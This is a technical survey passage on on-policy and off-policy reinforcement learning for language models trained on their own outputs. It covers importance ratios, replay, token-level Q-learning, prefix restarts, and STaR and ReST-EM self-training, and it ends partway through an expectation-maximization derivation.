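# Off-policy and on-policy training of language models on their own sampled outputs

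## What on-policy and off-policy mean for a model trained on its own text

A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). To generate text, software draws a token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. Since 2022 or so, developers have also trained models on text the models generated. The model generates many attempts at a mathematics or programming problem, a program checks the answers, and the training software adjusts the network's weights to make the successful attempts more likely. The model isn't given solutions from people or a stronger model to imitate.

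Reinforcement learning, which trains models using rewards, distinguishes on-policy from off-policy training by where the samples come from. On-policy training uses samples from the model that the next update will change. Off-policy training uses samples from a different model, which may be the same model from a few updates ago. The difference is often small, but the standard update rule is correct only for on-policy samples. Because fresh samples are slow to produce, most practical systems train on slightly older ones and have to deal with the resulting errors.

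### The model as a policy

Reinforcement learning describes a problem in terms of states, actions and rewards. A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. A language model fits this description fairly naturally, with the prefix (the prompt plus the tokens written so far) as the state and the next token as the action. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Bellman Policy Optimization* (2026) both define the next state as the current sequence with the chosen token added to the end. Writing stops when the model produces an end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit.

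In reinforcement learning, a finished output is called a trajectory. For a model that reasons before it answers, we can call it a chain, which consists of the reasoning tokens followed by a final answer. A verifier, which is a fixed program that compares the answer with the known one or runs tests on it, gives the whole chain a single reward at the end, usually 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. With this 0-or-1 reward, the expected reward on a problem is the probability that one attempt solves it.

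If $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a chain of $T$ tokens, $y_{<t}$ the tokens before position $t$, and $\theta$ the weights, then the policy $\pi_\theta$ gives the chain a probability, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, that is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) \cdot \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_{<T}).$$

One can also treat the whole chain as a single action, after which the episode ends. *CPGD* (2025) compares this response-level view with the token-level view, in which each token is an action. Both give a chain the same probability and reward. The choice starts to matter when correcting for samples from a model other than the one being trained, because the correction can be applied to single tokens or to whole chains.

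### The policy gradient, and where it assumes fresh samples

Training should raise the expected reward. For one prompt that is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x, y),$$

where the sum runs over every possible chain and $R$ is the verifier's score. The score of a given chain does not depend on the weights, so only the probabilities change when the weights do:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_{y} R(x, y)\, \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

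Nobody can enumerate all possible chains. The way out is the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$, which comes from differentiating a logarithm. Substituting it gives

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x, y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[ R(x, y) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \Big].$$

The sum is now an average over chains from $\pi_\theta$. This average is the policy gradient, the direction in weight space that raises expected reward. It is easy to estimate by drawing some chains, multiplying each one's reward by the gradient of its log-probability, and taking the mean. REINFORCE is the basic algorithm that follows this gradient.

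Without a baseline, a wrong chain with reward 0 contributes nothing to the update. Practitioners therefore subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward, usually the average reward of the chains for the same prompt. The difference $R - b$ is called the advantage. A wrong chain now has a negative advantage, so the update makes it less likely. A constant baseline doesn't change the expected gradient, because probabilities sum to 1 and so $\sum_y \pi_\theta \nabla \log \pi_\theta = \nabla \sum_y \pi_\theta = \nabla 1 = 0$. It does change how noisy the gradient estimate is. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline*, show that the baseline with the least noise is an average of the rewards, each weighted by the squared size of its chain's gradient. Computing those gradient sizes for every chain takes too much computation, so they make some simplifying assumptions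 and weight by chain length instead.

The last step of the derivation requires samples from the current model, because the $\pi_\theta$ that weights the average has the same parameters as the $\pi_\theta$ inside the logarithm. After one update the parameters are different, and the old chains are draws from a distribution that no longer appears in the formula. Hao and colleagues call the objective "inherently on-policy" for this reason. The basic algorithm in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) therefore samples trajectories from the current policy, computes advantages, makes one update and then samples again.

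### The importance ratio

Two names help here. The learner is the version of the model whose weights the trainer is updating, and the sampler is the version that produced the chains. (Reinforcement learning textbooks say target policy and behaviour policy.) Write $\mu$ for the sampler's distribution. Multiplying and dividing by $\mu$ turns an average over the learner's chains into an average over the sampler's:

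$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\Big[ \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\, R(x, y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \Big].$$

The fraction is the importance ratio: the learner's probability of the chain divided by the sampler's.

Suppose a problem admits only two chains, a right one with reward 1 and a wrong one with reward 0. The learner produces the right chain 50% of the time and the sampler produces it 80% of the time, so the sampler's average reward of 0.8 overstates how good the learner is. Weighting the right chain by its ratio, 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, corrects the average to 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5, which is the learner's true average reward. The ratio for the wrong chain is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so each of the few wrong chains in the batch counts for more.

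The correction is exact on average if the sampler gives some probability to everything the learner might write. In theory this condition nearly always holds, because language models give every token a nonzero probability, but it fails if the sampling software cuts off unlikely tokens. In practice, a chain with a one-in-a-billion chance under the sampler will almost certainly not appear in a batch of a few thousand, and no weighting of the batch can recover it.

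Length is a bigger problem, because the ratio for a chain is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the learner finds each of 1,000 tokens 1% more likely than the sampler did, the product is about 21,000. If it finds each 1% less likely, the product is about 1/23,000. In real chains, the token ratios fall on both sides of 1 and partly cancel, but the chain ratios still vary enormously. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, consider the chain-level gradient usually unusable because of this variation.

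The common substitute weights each token's gradient by that token's own ratio. Zheng and colleagues give a justification for it. Write the ratio of token $t$ as $1 + \delta_t$. If every $\delta_t$ is small, then

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 + \delta_t) \approx 1 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t,$$

and the gradient of the right-hand side, multiplied by the reward, is exactly the token-level update. So the token-level ratio is a first-order approximation to the correct one. It is good when learner and sampler are close, and it gets worse as the need for a correction grows. In the example with 1,000 tokens at +1%, the approximation gives 11 where the true product is about 21,000.

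The token-level ratio leaves out the probability that the learner would have reached the prefix, and there is some evidence that this omission harms training. In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) study GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used algorithm that weights token by token. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with 1,024 updates on each batch and loose limits on the ratios. Accuracy rose early and then collapsed. They suspected the tokens in below-average chains whose ratios had fallen almost to zero. Leaving those tokens out of the update did not prevent the collapse, but leaving out the tokens that came after them did. These later tokens had ordinary ratios, but they followed a prefix that the learner would now hardly ever write.

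### Where the terms come from

The terms "on-policy" and "off-policy" are older than language models and are usually illustrated with two algorithms, Q-learning (Chris Watkins, 1989) and SARSA (Rummery and Niranjan, some years later). Both estimate the value of each action in each state, and after each step they move the estimate towards the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next action. SARSA uses the next action the agent actually takes. It is on-policy because it learns the value of the policy it is following, including any random exploration. Q-learning uses the action with the highest estimated value, whether or not the agent takes it. It is off-policy because it learns about the best policy while following another one.

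In a textbook example, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff and makes a random move 10% of the time. Q-learning learns the shortest path, which runs along the edge, so the random moves sometimes send the agent over. SARSA learns a longer path further from the edge because its estimates account for the random moves, and it collects more reward during training.

One-step Q-learning needs no importance ratio because its target uses the best next action, which does not depend on what the sampler does next. The policy gradient has no such target, so using it with chains sampled from another policy requires either a ratio or a justification for omitting it.

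### Off-policy is not the same as offline

Offline training means learning from a fixed dataset. Levine and colleagues distinguish it from classic off-policy learning, in which each version of the policy adds new experience to a store called a replay buffer, and the next version trains on everything in the store. In offline learning, some policy, possibly an unknown one, collects the data once, and the learner doesn't interact with the environment until training is over. Levine and colleagues warn that many methods that can handle off-policy data still fail to learn well from offline data unless they also get some on-policy interaction.

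*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) avoids a third term, "batch" reinforcement learning, because some writers use it for offline learning and others use it for methods that work in rounds and collect new data between rounds.

*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes offline from online training by whether the dataset is fixed, and off-policy from on-policy training by whose trajectories the learner trains on. Both offline and online training can include on-policy and off-policy updates. Suppose a developer samples 100,000 chains from a model and trains that model on them without sampling again. The training is offline throughout, but only the first update is on-policy, because the learner differs from the sampler after that. If the developer instead samples a new batch every four updates, the training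 is online, but three of every four updates are off-policy.

### How a model's own samples become off-policy

It takes surprisingly little for a model's own text to stop being on-policy:

- The trainer makes several updates on one batch. After the first update the learner has moved, and the rest of the batch comes from a version that no longer exists; Tian and colleagues give four updates per batch as a typical setting for GRPO.
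- The chains come from an older checkpoint, either because someone stored them or because sampling and training run at the same time. In the second case, as Zheng and colleagues note, a single chain can contain tokens from several versions of the model.
- The prompt at sampling time differs from the prompt in training, for instance because it contained a hint or the answer. The weights are the same, but a model's distribution depends on the prompt as much as on the weights.
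- The sampling software uses a temperature other than 1, which means that it divides the model's raw scores by a number $T$ before turning them into probabilities. A token with a 90% chance against a single rival at 10% drops to 75% at $T = 2$ and rises to almost 99% at $T = 0.5$.
- The sampling software and the training software do their arithmetic differently, so that identical weights give slightly different probabilities. *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* (2026) goes as far as to treat the two as separate policies.

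Temperature is easy to overlook when the chains come from the current weights. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) classes any $T \neq 1$ as off-policy when the training formula uses the unscaled probabilities. According to *Let it Calm* (2025), a temperature far from 1 can make the gradient estimate very noisy, and keeping the best of several chains or filtering some out also changes the distribution, even if every chain came from the current weights. Training only on the correct chains is therefore not training on a plain sample from the learner.

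### How researchers use the words

Usage varies. In their survey of methods applied after a model's initial training on bulk text, Zhao and colleagues classify methods mainly by the source of the trajectories. On-policy learning uses rollouts from the current policy, and off-policy learning uses everything else: human demonstrations, a teacher model's outputs, verified solutions, and replayed traces from earlier policies. They say the labels mark a dominant tendency and are not fixed. The off-policy category is wide enough to include data that call for rather different treatment. A chain that the same model wrote ten updates ago will usually still be likely under the current policy, while a human solution may contain steps that the model would almost never write.

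Other authors define on-policy training less strictly. Zheng and colleagues call training on-policy when the sampler and learner are identical, ignoring numerical differences between the sampling and training software. Tian and colleagues observe that standard GRPO is "almost never strictly on-policy" and call it near on-policy, though they note that its success is usually attributed to an on-policy design.

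Hao and colleagues compared "exact" and "loose" on-policy training by running GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter model with one update per batch (exact) and with two (loose). With a single attempt per problem, the exact run solved 55.4% of AIME 2024, a competition mathematics exam, and the loose run solved 53.5%. On the 2025 exam, they solved 38.4% and 36.2% respectively. But with sixteen attempts per problem, the loose run did better on the 2025 exam, 66.7% to 62.7%. These gaps are modest, and the second update was not the only difference between the runs, because the loose run's objective also had a small extra term to keep its outputs varied. Both runs sampled at a temperature of 0.6, so even the exact run is strictly on-policy only if the trainer also divides its own scores by 0.6.

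From here on, training is strictly on-policy when the chains come from the learner's current distribution, and off-policy when they come from any other, however close. For old samples, the simplest measure of how far off-policy they are is staleness, the number of weight updates the learner has made since the version that produced the sample. Fresh chains have staleness 0. Tian and colleagues instead count updates per batch, so their on-policy case is 1, and their typical setting of 4 corresponds to staleness 0, 1, 2 and 3 over the course of a batch. Staleness doesn't account for a changed prompt, a changed temperature or a numerical gap, so chains with staleness 0 can still be off-policy.

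## How generating text differs from acting in a fixed environment

Researchers developed most off-policy methods for robots and games, where an agent acts and its environment responds. A model writing a chain of reasoning gets no response until the verifier scores the finished chain. This difference changes how old samples are useful, but it doesn't change the importance ratio.

### States, scores and starting points

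When a robot pushes a cup, it is uncertain where the cup will end up. Reinforcement learning describes this uncertainty with transition probabilities, the chance of each next state given the current state and the action. A language model has no transition probabilities to learn when it generates text, because the next state is always the prefix plus the chosen token. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, therefore attributes all the randomness to the policy.

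Software can also restore any state exactly. To return to the 400th token of an old chain, it feeds the first 400 tokens to the model again. A robot that has knocked a cup off a table can't restore the earlier state this way.

Board games are closer to text generation, because a chess program knows the rules and can set up any position. But chess has an opponent, and different orders of moves can lead to the same position. Once two chains for the same prompt differ, they can never reach the same prefix, because a prefix contains every token so far. Training on one prefix helps the model at another only because the same weights process both.

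The verifier is a fixed program that always gives the same chain the same score, so a label on an old chain stays valid however much the model changes. A robot that repeats the same actions may get a different result, so a recorded reward is only one draw from several possible outcomes. A chain's advantage does go out of date, because it is the chain's score minus the model's success rate on the problem. If the model solved a problem 20% of the time when it wrote a correct chain, that chain's advantage was 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Once the model solves the problem 90% of the time, the chain's advantage is only 0.1.

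The starting point also differs, since robot controllers often start from random weights, while a pretrained language model already writes sensible text. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Back to Basics* that such a model puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, despite its enormous vocabulary. That keeps the gradient estimates fairly steady, but it also limits the range of outputs the model samples. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, study problems that a model almost never solves in 512 attempts. On such a problem, every chain in a batch usually fails, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from it.

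Sampling is slow because the sampler has to generate a chain one token at a time, while the trainer can process all the tokens of a finished chain in parallel. According to *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), sampling often takes more than 70% of total training time. This is the main reason to use a chain more than once.

### The importance ratio is the same, but chains are long

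One might expect known transitions to make it easier to correct for old samples. They don't, because the correction never needed the transition probabilities in the first place. Write $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ for the chance that action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ leads to state $s_{t+1}$. The ratio for a whole trajectory in any environment is

$$\frac{p(s_1)\prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)}{p(s_1)\prod_t \mu(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)} = \prod_t \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

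The environment treats both policies alike, so its probabilities cancel. A robot's trainer can compute this ratio without knowing any physics.

The ratio is hard to use for text because generated sequences are long. A steady 1% difference per step compounds to only about 1.6 over 50 actions, but to about 21,000 over 1,000 tokens and about 10⁴³ over 10,000 tokens, which is not an unusual length for a reasoning model's output.

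When the current model gives some tokens a higher probability than the model that sampled them did, and others a lower one, the differences only partly cancel. Suppose the ratio of the two probabilities is 1.1 or 0.9 for each token, with equal chance and independently of the other tokens. The average ratio is exactly 1, both for a token and for a whole chain. But the average squared ratio is 1.01 per token, which compounds to about 21,000 over 1,000 tokens. A typical chain has a ratio of about 1/150, while a few have enormous ratios. By the usual rule of thumb, 21,000 of these chains give about as much information as one chain freshly sampled from the current model.

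### What replay and Q-learning have left to learn

Each record in a classical replay buffer holds a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The record remains evidence about the environment whichever policy took the action, so Q-learning can keep using it.

A record from the middle of a chain gives the trainer no new information about the environment, because the next state can be worked out in advance and the reward is zero until the last token. Only the final score is informative, and the trainer can recompute it at any time by rerunning the scoring program. Storing a correct chain mainly saves the trainer from having to search for it again. If a model solves a problem once in 500 attempts, it must sample 500 chains on average to find a correct one.

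Replay has a different purpose in text generation than in a fixed environment. *ReFlow* (2026) recommends it mainly because the sampler then has fewer new chains to generate, and leaves open whether replay can speed up training without making the model learn worse.

Two other papers from 2026 suggest that copying the classical method unchanged doesn't work. A common version, prioritized replay, draws the most informative records more often. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay* reports that this fails for language models because the policy changes so quickly. Chains with a high early priority keep dominating the draws long after they stop being useful, as one would expect if their advantages have shrunk. The paper therefore lowers a chain's priority as it ages. Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, instead delete every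 chain older than a fixed number of training steps and add the remaining chains with the largest advantages to a normal batch of fresh ones. This beat both GRPO and plain replay on five mathematics benchmarks, with models of three sizes.

### Values for single tokens

Q-learning might still help identify which tokens contributed to the final reward, since the verifier only scores the chain as a whole. A token-level Q-function would estimate the final reward after each possible next token. This function is simpler than usual for text because there is no reward along the way, so the value of a token is just the value of the prefix it produces.

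Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, learned such values from fixed datasets, using the small model GPT-2. Their method, ILQL, estimates a value $Q$ for each next token and a value $V$ for each prefix. It moves $Q$ towards the reward plus the next prefix's $V$, and $V$ towards the upper end of the $Q$ values for tokens in the data. To generate text, it multiplies each token's probability under an ordinary fine-tuned model by $e^{\beta(Q-V)}$, where $\beta$ sets how strongly the learned values change the probabilities.

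In one test, the model asked another model questions about a hidden picture and lost a point for every turn until the dialogue identified the picture. ILQL had no advantage over fine-tuning on the best dialogues, scoring −5.21 against −5.07. Snell and colleagues then added a penalty for questions that drew a yes or no, which were common in the data. With this penalty, ILQL scored −5.57 and fine-tuning scored −7.48. A simpler method, which estimates the value of the data's own behaviour and then picks the token with the highest estimated value, scored nearly as well as ILQL, at −5.91.

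On Reddit comments, where nobody replies to the model, ILQL tied with this simpler method on two of three rewards and scored clearly higher on the third, 9.83 to 6.23. It also took twice as long to train as ordinary fine-tuning and needed three networks. The results favour token-level values mostly in tasks where good behaviour differs from the behaviour in the data and where someone replies to the model.

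Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, showed that a language model already has the form of a Q-function. They consider reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The best policy there satisfies

$$\pi(a \mid s) = e^{(Q(s,a) - V(s))/\beta}, \qquad V(s) = \beta \log \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}.$$

A language model turns its raw scores (logits) into probabilities with the same formula, so its logits are the optimal Q-values for some reward. That reward may have no connection to correct answers, and the model needs training to make it the right one.

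Rafailov and colleagues studied models trained with DPO (direct preference optimization), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In one hand-picked example, they took a summary of a post about a job interview and inserted two errors, a 250k salary and a management position. The token-level rewards implied by the trained model singled out both errors, although training had only compared whole answers. They also searched for high-probability answers by keeping five candidates at each step instead of one, which raised how often a judge preferred the model's summaries by 10–15%. Keeping more than five made the summaries much longer and worse.

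Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025), in *ShiQ*, set out to make Q-learning practical for language models. They identify several obstacles:

- Standard methods keep extra copies of the network, which are expensive when each has billions of weights.
- The pretrained logits are a good policy but poor Q-values. Even with zero reward everywhere, when the model should stay as it is, the usual loss would change it.
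- The usual update moves the reward back by one token at a time. In a simple table of values, a reward at the end of a 1,000-token chain needs 1,000 updates to reach the first token.

Their solution measures everything relative to the reference model and connects each prefix directly to the final reward. For every position $t$ in a chain, the optimal model satisfies

$$R(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\ge t} \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\ge t} \mid x, y_{<t})} = \beta\big(v_\theta(x, y_{<t}) - v_{\text{ref}}(x, y_{<t})\big),$$

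where $y_{\ge t}$ is the rest of the chain and $v$ is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits at that prefix. ShiQ minimizes the squared difference between the two sides. The sampler's probabilities don't appear, so the chains can come from anywhere. (OAPL, another method for old samples, also uses regression on log-ratios.) The guarantee that this finds the best policy requires data that cover everything the reference model could write, which no finite dataset does.

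ShiQ performed about as well as CoPG, a method that treats the whole answer as one action, when each task was a single answer scored once at the end. This suggests that token-level values add little when the only reward comes at the end.

### The case for plain REINFORCE

*Back to Basics* goes further, arguing that because the transitions are known and the only reward comes at the end, one can treat the whole answer as a single action and use REINFORCE. In 2024 the usual algorithm for training language models on human preferences was PPO (proximal policy optimization), which adds a second network to estimate the value of each prefix and clips updates when a token's importance ratio moves too far from 1. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that these parts solve problems that a pretrained model hardly has.

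"Back to Basics" (Ahmadian et al., 2024) tested PPO's components separately. One PPO setting trades noise in the gradient estimate against bias, and the noisiest, least biased choice gave the highest reward. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing both the clipping and the probability ratio did not hurt performance. The paper then compared complete methods on 7-billion-parameter models, using GPT-4 to judge their answers against reference answers. On summaries, REINFORCE with a simple baseline beat the reference in 70.7% of comparisons and PPO in 67.6%. On a dialogue dataset with a Llama model, REINFORCE won 55.3% and PPO 32.0%. A variant called RLOO, which samples several answers and uses the average reward of the others as each one's baseline, won 77.9% on summaries and 64.1% on dialogue with four samples.

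The dialogue gap is suspiciously large. PPO's answers averaged 16.5 tokens, against 47.2 for REINFORCE, so PPO may have been badly tuned. The answers were also short by today's standards. RLOO's averaged about 60 tokens, a length over which a steady 1% difference per token compounds to a factor of less than 2. We therefore can't infer much from these results about correcting stale chains of several thousand tokens.

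Later work supports the argument for fresh samples. Setlur and colleagues still used REINFORCE in 2026, with the group's average reward as the baseline. The evidence on reused samples is more mixed. In *Thinking Seeds*, Yang, Bi and colleagues (2026) measured clipping in a reasoning model trained with 16 updates per batch. Clipping was again rare, affecting about 1.8 tokens in 10,000 early in a chain and 2.8 near the end. But the run Tian and colleagues studied, which made 1,024 updates per batch, collapsed. Plain REINFORCE seems safe if the learner stays close to the sampler, but pretraining doesn't guarantee that it will.

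*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) takes the single-action view further and concludes that GRPO is reinforcement learning mostly in name. If rewards are 0 or 1, every token gets equal credit and the ratios stay within the clipping limits, GRPO amounts to fine-tuning on the model's own chains, with positive weights on correct chains and negative weights on wrong ones. In the paper's experiments on school mathematics and number puzzles, this fine-tuning performed about as well as GRPO.

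That is partly a disagreement about terminology, since REINFORCE with a 0-or-1 reward and a baseline has the same form. The useful part of the result is that, even after the simplification, the model still has to sample new chains and still learns from the incorrect ones.

### Restarting from old prefixes

Because a text prefix can be restored exactly, the current model can continue a prefix from an old chain, which avoids most of these difficulties. The new tokens are on-policy given that prefix, so the trainer needs no importance ratio for them. Reinforcement learning researchers have long studied restarts of this kind, but they require a simulator that can return to a chosen state. For text, every stored chain supplies thousands of such states.

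In PrefixRL, Setlur and colleagues use restarts for problems that are too hard to learn from directly. They sample from the base model until it solves each problem once, and keep the opening part of that chain. The model is then trained both on the original problem and on the problem with this opening attached. The opening is masked, so its tokens contribute nothing to the gradient. Compared with fine-tuning on the same correct chains before reinforcement learning, PrefixRL reached the same training reward with half the computation, including the computation used to find the chains, and ended with over three times the reward. Even training only on problems with openings attached improved performance on the original problems. This transfer is possible because a network shares its weights across prefixes, unlike a table that stores a separate value for each one.

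Thinking Seeds applies the idea continuously, using the model's recent chains, whether right or wrong. Yang and colleagues motivate it with an experiment in which an earlier checkpoint wrote the first half of each chain and the final checkpoint wrote the rest. With eight or more attempts per problem, the two checkpoints together solved more of the hard problems than the final checkpoint did alone. Training had apparently made some useful partial solutions too rare for the final model to find.

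The training procedure works in cycles of $T$ steps:

1. The current model writes chains for the next $T$ batches.
2. The trainer uses the first batch as it is, which is ordinary on-policy training.
3. For each later batch, software cuts every chain off partway, typically after 30–50% of its tokens.
4. The model as it stands at that step continues from each prefix, and the verifier scores the completed chain.

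The trainer then either trains on the old prefix tokens as well, weighting each by its importance ratio (the unmasked variant), or uses the prefix only as context (the masked variant).

Yang and colleagues give a theoretical reason to prefer masking. They put a limit on the error that comes from leaving the prefix out of a token's ratio. In the gradient at position $t$, it is at most

$$G_t \sqrt{2 \sum_{j<t} \bar{K}_j},$$

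where $G_t$ is the largest expected gradient that any prefix can give at that position and $\bar{K}_j$ is the average KL divergence between the two models' choices at token $j$. If the models differ equally at every token, the limit is about ten times higher at token 1,000 than at token 10. This is an upper bound, so the true error may be much smaller. The masked variant doesn't have this error, but it optimizes a slightly different goal: the expected reward when starting from these prefixes, mixed with the usual expected reward from the prompt alone.

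The results below are average percentages of problems solved in one attempt. The mathematics rows cover six benchmarks, and the code row covers LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

| Task and model size | Fresh chains only | Restarts, unmasked | Restarts, masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7 billion | 48.30 | 51.16 | not tested |
| Mathematics, 1.5 billion | 53.77 | 54.45 | not tested |
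| Code, 4 billion | 48.58 | 50.20 | 52.19 |

On code, restarting from old prefixes helped, and leaving the old tokens out of the update added about two more points. Both variants trained on the same kind of data, so this is decent evidence that the old prefixes were useful as starting points. But Yang and colleagues trained each configuration only once, and they note that the small gain on the 1.5-billion-parameter model could be due to chance. They also report the best of several settings for mathematics, whereas for code they carried settings over without a new search.

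The method wasn't very sensitive to those settings. On the 7-billion-parameter model, every cycle length from 2 to 16 steps beat fresh chains by more than two points. Keeping 90% of each chain reduced the gain, perhaps because the current model then had little left to write. The choice of where to cut mattered more. On the smaller model, cutting at tokens where the old model had been most uncertain scored 49.46, well below ordinary training.

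Restarts also increase the total number of tokens the model writes, by 44% with half of each chain kept and eight-step cycles. Each training step took only 10–20% longer, partly because a model can read an old prefix much faster than it can write a new one.

### When the environment returns

All of this assumes that the model writes every token after the prompt, but a model that uses tools may write a search query, receive a page of results and continue from there. The next state then depends on outside text that the model can't predict with certainty.

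When the model uses tools, the importance ratio still includes only the tokens that the model wrote, because the tool's probabilities cancel just as a robot's physics do. But restoring a prefix no longer restores the situation if the model has since deleted a file or sent a message. The same search may also return different results a month later, so an old chain may be out of date. Stored transitions become useful for learning again, because they record how the tool responded.

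Token-level methods also have more information to learn from when rewards arrive during the interaction. Clavier and colleagues tested ShiQ on BFCL-V3, a benchmark in which a model calls software functions over several turns and can earn a reward at each turn. ShiQ outperformed both CoPG and a multi-turn version of DPO on this benchmark, although it had only matched CoPG on single answers.

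## Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers: STaR and ReST-EM

The simplest way to train a model on its own chains is to freeze a checkpoint, sample many chains from it, keep the ones the verifier accepts, and fine-tune on them as ordinary text. The developer then samples from the new model and repeats. This procedure has several names, and we call all its versions filtered self-training. The basic version makes many updates on chains from one frozen checkpoint, so it is off-policy almost throughout, but it uses no importance ratios.

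### STaR's loop

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR* (short for Self-Taught Reasoner), started from GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Their loop runs as follows:

1. The current model attempts each training problem once. The prompt includes a few worked examples, so that the model reasons before it answers.
2. Software discards every chain with a wrong final answer.
3. The trainer fine-tunes the original GPT-J, rather than the latest version, on the chains that remain.
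4. The fine-tuned model becomes the sampler for the next round. The loop ends when accuracy stops rising.

(The full method also retries failed problems with the answer in the prompt. The STaR results below leave that out unless stated.)

Zelikman and colleagues point out that this approximates a policy gradient. With a reward of 1 for a correct chain, 0 for a wrong one and no baseline, the gradient estimated from $N$ sampled chains is

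$$\nabla J(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i \,:\, y_i \text{ correct}} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i).$$

Wrong chains have zero reward, so they add nothing to the sum, which has the same effect as filtering them out. The first step of fine-tuning uses the same sum but divides it by the number of chains kept instead of $N$, which changes the length of the step but not its direction. So if the chains are fresh samples from the learner and all count equally, the first step is a REINFORCE step.

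STaR departs from this in three ways. First, it decodes greedily, taking the most likely token every time instead of drawing one at random. This makes the gradient less noisy, but a problem the model would solve in 20% of random samples contributes nothing if its greedy chain is wrong. Zelikman and colleagues tried sampling at temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 and got worse models, because more chains reached the right answer through bad reasoning.

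STaR also makes many updates on the same chains. The first round has 40 training steps and each later round has 20% more than the one before, so the tenth has about 200. Only the first step in a round could be on-policy.

Zelikman and colleagues restart STaR from the original model each round to avoid overfitting, so after the first round even the first update is off-policy. In round two, the original GPT-J trains on chains sampled from the fine-tuned model. The sampler has therefore had more training than the learner, whereas old samples usually come from a less trained version of the learner.

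On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, STaR reached 68.8%. GPT-J scored 36.6% when prompted with worked examples and 60.0% when fine-tuned to give the answer directly. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, STaR reached 10.1%, compared with 3.1% for the prompted GPT-J and 5.8% for the fine-tuned one. The final GSM8K model was trained on chains for only 25% of the training problems, because there were no correct chains for the rest.

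These figures are dated. *AdaSTaR* (Koh, Oh and colleagues, 2025) ran the same loop on Qwen 2.5 3B, a newer model half the size of GPT-J, and the model reached 76.0% on GSM8K.

CommonsenseQA accuracy also depended on having the worked examples in the prompt during fine-tuning, and fell from 68.8% to 60.9% without them. Keeping them in makes the training prompt match the sampling prompt, which removes one way for the chains to be off-policy, though the examples may have helped for other reasons.

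### ReST-EM as expectation-maximization

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, gave the loop a firmer theoretical basis by deriving their version, ReST-EM, from expectation-maximization (EM), a standard statistical method for models with a hidden variable. Here the hidden variable is which correct chain the model writes. ReST-EM samples many chains per problem at a temperature of 0.7 instead of decoding one greedily.

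Let $s_\theta(x)$ be the probability that one chain solves prompt $x$, and let $q$ be any distribution over the correct chains for that prompt. Because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms,

$$\log s_\theta(x) = \log \sum_{y} q(y)\, \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{q(y)} \;\ge\; \sum_{y} q(y) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{q(y)} = -\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta),$$

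where the sums run over correct chains. KL is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution lies from $q$. Call the right-hand side the lower bound, $L(\theta, q)$. EM raises it in two alternating steps:

- **E-step.** Hold the weights at $\theta_t$ and choose the best $q$. This is the model's own distribution with the wrong chains removed and the rest rescaled: $q_{t+1}(y) = \pi_{\theta_t}(y \mid x) / s_{\theta_t}(x)$ for correct $y$. In practice, one samples chains and keeps the correct ones.
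- **M-step.** Hold $q_{t+1}$ fixed and choose the weights that maximize $\sum_y q_{t+1}(y) \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. This is ordinary fine-tuning on the kept chains.

After the E-step the bound equals $\log s_{\theta_t}(x)$ exactly. The M-step can only raise it, so

$$\log s_{\theta_{t+1}}(x) \ge L(\theta_{t+1}, q_{t+1}) \ge L(\theta_t, q_{t+1}) = \log s_{\theta_t}(x).$$

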